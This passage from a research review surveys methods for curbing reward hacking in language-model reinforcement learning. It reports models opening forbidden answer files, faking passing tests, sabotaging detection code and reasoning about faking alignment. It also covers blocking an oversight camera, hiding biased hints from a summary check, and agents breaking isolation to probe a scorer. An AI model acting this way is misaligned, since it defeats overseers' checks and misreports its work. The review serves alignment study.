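None of this stopped the reward from helping. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on ten benchmarks:

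| Model | Science and general, correctness only | With quality | Mathematics, correctness only | With quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

The likely reason is that the model used to learn nothing from groups in which every answer was correct, but now learns from them to reason in a way that also works on harder problems. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 11% more computing time, but its accuracy also rose faster.

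Other work from 2026 uses potentials within a response, where they can have an effect. *SHAPE* (2026) rewards each segment of reasoning for raising a potential, and uses a discount factor that depends on length. The task normally has no discount, so this breaks the condition that the two must match. With a factor of 0.9, the reward for each segment is reduced by a tenth of the potential it reaches, so a segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.31 instead of 0.4. Every additional segment brings another reduction, which discourages long solutions, presumably on purpose.

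*PGPO* (2026) states the theorem more carefully, limiting it to fixed potentials. Its own potentials are estimated from the group's attempts, so they change as the model learns. The method turns the difference between consecutive potentials into an advantage. This resembles Schulman and colleagues' generalised advantage estimation, but with group statistics in place of a critic.

### Bounding a preference score

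In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model that has learned from human preferences can give a very high score to a response that people would dislike. Further training on that score tends to produce such responses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of rescaling the score to prevent this. They conclude that the reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off.

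Their own method, preference as reward, uses

reward = σ(score of the response − score of a reference response)

The reference comes from the model before this training. Under the usual assumption about how people choose, the result is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

Raising a response from 1 below the reference to 1 above it increases this reward from 0.27 to 0.73. Raising it from 4 above to 8 above adds less than 0.02, although the raw score rises twice as much. The model gains little by chasing extreme scores, which are the ones most likely to be mistakes. (An algorithm that rescales rewards within each group, as GRPO does, could stretch those small differences out again.)

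The method doesn't preserve the ranking of policies. A model that always scores 1 above the reference gets a reward of 0.73. A model that scores 5 above the reference half the time and 2 below it the other half has a higher average score, 1.5, but an average reward of only 0.56. This is acceptable here because the raw score is a proxy, and there is no trusted task reward whose ranking needs to be preserved.

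Fu and colleagues found that, on a model with 2 billion parameters, preference as reward beat the other rescaling methods by at least 5 percentage points on a standard test of response quality. It also resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data. The study measured response quality, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to pursue quality or high scores from the reward model.

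### Penalising internal signs of cheating

A model's internal activity may show that it is cheating even when the task reward doesn't. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used such a sign as the basis for a penalty in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

The model, which had 9 billion parameters, played a number game that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file next to the problem held the exact number, and the prompt included an instruction not to open it. A solution earned 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, and a little less on later attempts, down to a minimum of 0.8. A model that could have found the target by trial and error could therefore still earn more by opening the file.

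The penalty is based on a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones. For each attempt, the program records the peak activity along that direction, compares it with the peaks from the other attempts in the group, and subtracts a multiple of the difference from the reward.

Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. With the real penalty, the model nearly stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 0.96 to 0.98 of the problems without opening it. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

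The penalised models were "honest" in the sense that they obeyed the instruction about the file. Fel and colleagues also claim that these models solved the problems for the right reasons, but this is less certain. The target in this game was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could get full reward without peeking or searching.

The chess results bear more directly on learned goals. Fel and colleagues gave the same models chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the answer, without any training on chess:

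| Model | Opened the file | Solved without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO on the number game | 99% | 1% |
| With the penalty on the number game | At most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

In this experiment, two versions of the same model were trained on the same task, one with an extra term in the reward, and then behaved very differently on a new task. The new task was deliberately similar to the training task, so the results could be explained by one version learning to open the answer file and the other learning to leave it alone, without either having a broader aim such as winning or obeying.

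Under the published formula, the penalty shrinks when the task rewards in a group are nearly equal. If the model peeks and earns full reward on every attempt, the penalty is 0. The penalty can keep cheating from becoming widespread, but it probably couldn't reverse cheating that was already widespread.

Training against an internal signal may also change the signal. In the version where training could lower the penalty by directly altering the model's internal activity, the original detector's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, little better than chance. In the other versions it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted detector reached at least 0.97 in every case, so the information was still there in a different form.

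The same researchers compared changing the reward with another intervention against sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Sycophancy grew during training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, although fewer than 1% of the examples looked sycophantic. Adjusting the reward of individual examples reduced it only by making the model learn less of everything. Penalising the model's reliance on an internal direction for sycophancy kept it near its earlier level and preserved the other gains. An added reward can only act on examples of the behaviour, and the training data contained hardly any.

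Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, left a flawed reward unchanged and restricted how it could change the network. They first trained a model briefly on clean examples and identified the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they allowed updates only along those directions. The task was mathematics with a loophole in the training prompts. Under ordinary training, accuracy without the loophole peaked at about 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and 0 after two. With the restriction, accuracy was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. This is a preliminary result on one small model, and the method depends on having clean examples.

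### Replacing the agent's forecast with an overseer's

An agent can hack a reward over several steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking*, try to prevent this by changing what each step gets credit for. In ordinary training, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. In MONA, it gets credit only for

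immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the action to be later. The agent optimises one step at a time and relies on the overseer for foresight.

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and receives a reward if the program passes. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step when the program later passes, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards that step only according to the overseer's judgement of the tests, so making the next step easier brings no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues found that the model learned to write easy tests under ordinary training but not under MONA.

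In the second test, a model has to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from its summary. The reward is based on past decisions that were biased by nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to include hints of nationality in the summary, because they helped it make decisions that earned reward. MONA removed the incentive to do this.

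The third is a grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designer wants one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects one there. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent did the intended task.

MONA's formula is nearly the same as the most short-sighted setting of Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided learning. Cheng and colleagues start with a short horizon to speed up learning, then lengthen it during training because they trust the reward and want to remove the effects of errors in the heuristic. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues permanently limit how far ahead the agent plans because they distrust what it would find by optimising the reward over many steps.

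Because of this limit, a MONA agent would stay at the wall if its overseer was wrong about which way to go in the corridor. It also can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer wouldn't approve its first step. Yang and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that a sparse reward allowed. Under MONA, an agent could learn such a move only if the overseer could see its merit in advance.

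The overseer must also judge the action before seeing its outcome. If approval depends on the outcome, the agent again gains by influencing later steps. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within one step, which for a language model may be an entire response.

MONA removes the credit that would reinforce a multi-step hack, so it is reasonable to expect agents trained with it to be less inclined to hack afterwards. However, the tests measure the agents' behaviour only in the training task, not in new ones.

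### The same reward with a different explanation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested what a model learns from reward hacking beyond the hack itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a pretrained model and used invented documents or the prompt to teach it ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

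The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, in ways the training had not rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

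Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the problems remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools. An evaluator who tested only chats would have concluded that the training had fixed them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt during reinforcement learning to present cheating as acceptable, for example because it would help the developers find faults in their environments. The reward function stayed the same and the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

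Their explanation is that the model learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding it for cheating against the developers' wishes therefore also strengthens the other traits it associates with an agent that would do that. When the prompt permits cheating, the same action doesn't imply those traits.

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that a model's goal is what its reward function ranks highest, since the ranking was the same in both cases. It fits the theory that reward strengthens the computations behind the rewarded action. However, the prompt is part of the state, so the two models did not learn from identical experience. The second may have learned to cheat when it has permission, and the prompts in the later tests did not give permission.

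Changing the explanation doesn't always work. Fel and colleagues tried the same technique against sycophancy, and it did no better than lowering the learning rate. This result fits their view that the sycophancy came from the training data as a whole. The data contained hardly any specific acts for a prompt to excuse.

### What behaviour and stated reasoning can show

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid worlds that test for safe behaviour. Each has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In one grid world, an interruption sometimes shuts the agent down, and the hidden score is higher for agents that don't avoid the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached the maximum of about 40, while GPT-5-mini scored −18.

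According to its written reasoning, the model had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose. When the shutdown came, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. An observer who saw only its behaviour would have thought it accepted human control.

In a boat-racing world, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one square for reward and never went round the course. It continued even after its reasoning described this movement. Çağatan and Zhao had deliberately not told the models what the task was, so some of what looks like reward hacking may have happened because the models didn't know the task. When they told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without any instruction.

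They also trained smaller models on the visible reward and report that this widened the gap between the two scores. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding routine quickly, and they settled into it before trying anything safer. Greater initial ability can thus reduce the exploration that would have revealed a better policy.

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows the same difficulty outside a controlled test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to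 have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

That finding has several possible explanations. An agent that seeks reward would want to know how the scorer works, so the finding bears on the dispute over whether trained agents seek reward. But an agent that wanted to complete the task would also want to know this if it had no other way to learn what counted as completion. The behavior could also be a habit from training on programming tasks, where looking at the tests often helps, with no further goal behind it.

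The messages are useful because they show what the agents discussed as well as what they did. But messages are also behaviour that training shapes. A model can give a reason that had little influence on its choice, or omit one that influenced it. Penalising visible signs of misconduct, in actions or in reasoning, does not necessarily remove its cause.

The incident also doesn't show what shaping contributed, since there was no second group of agents with a different reward. Testing the three explanations would require changing one thing at a time. If agents looked for a scorer even in a task where the instructions defined success completely and nothing was scored, the second explanation would be much less likely. Distinguishing reward-seeking from habit would be harder, and would need a task in which studying the tests lowers the score.
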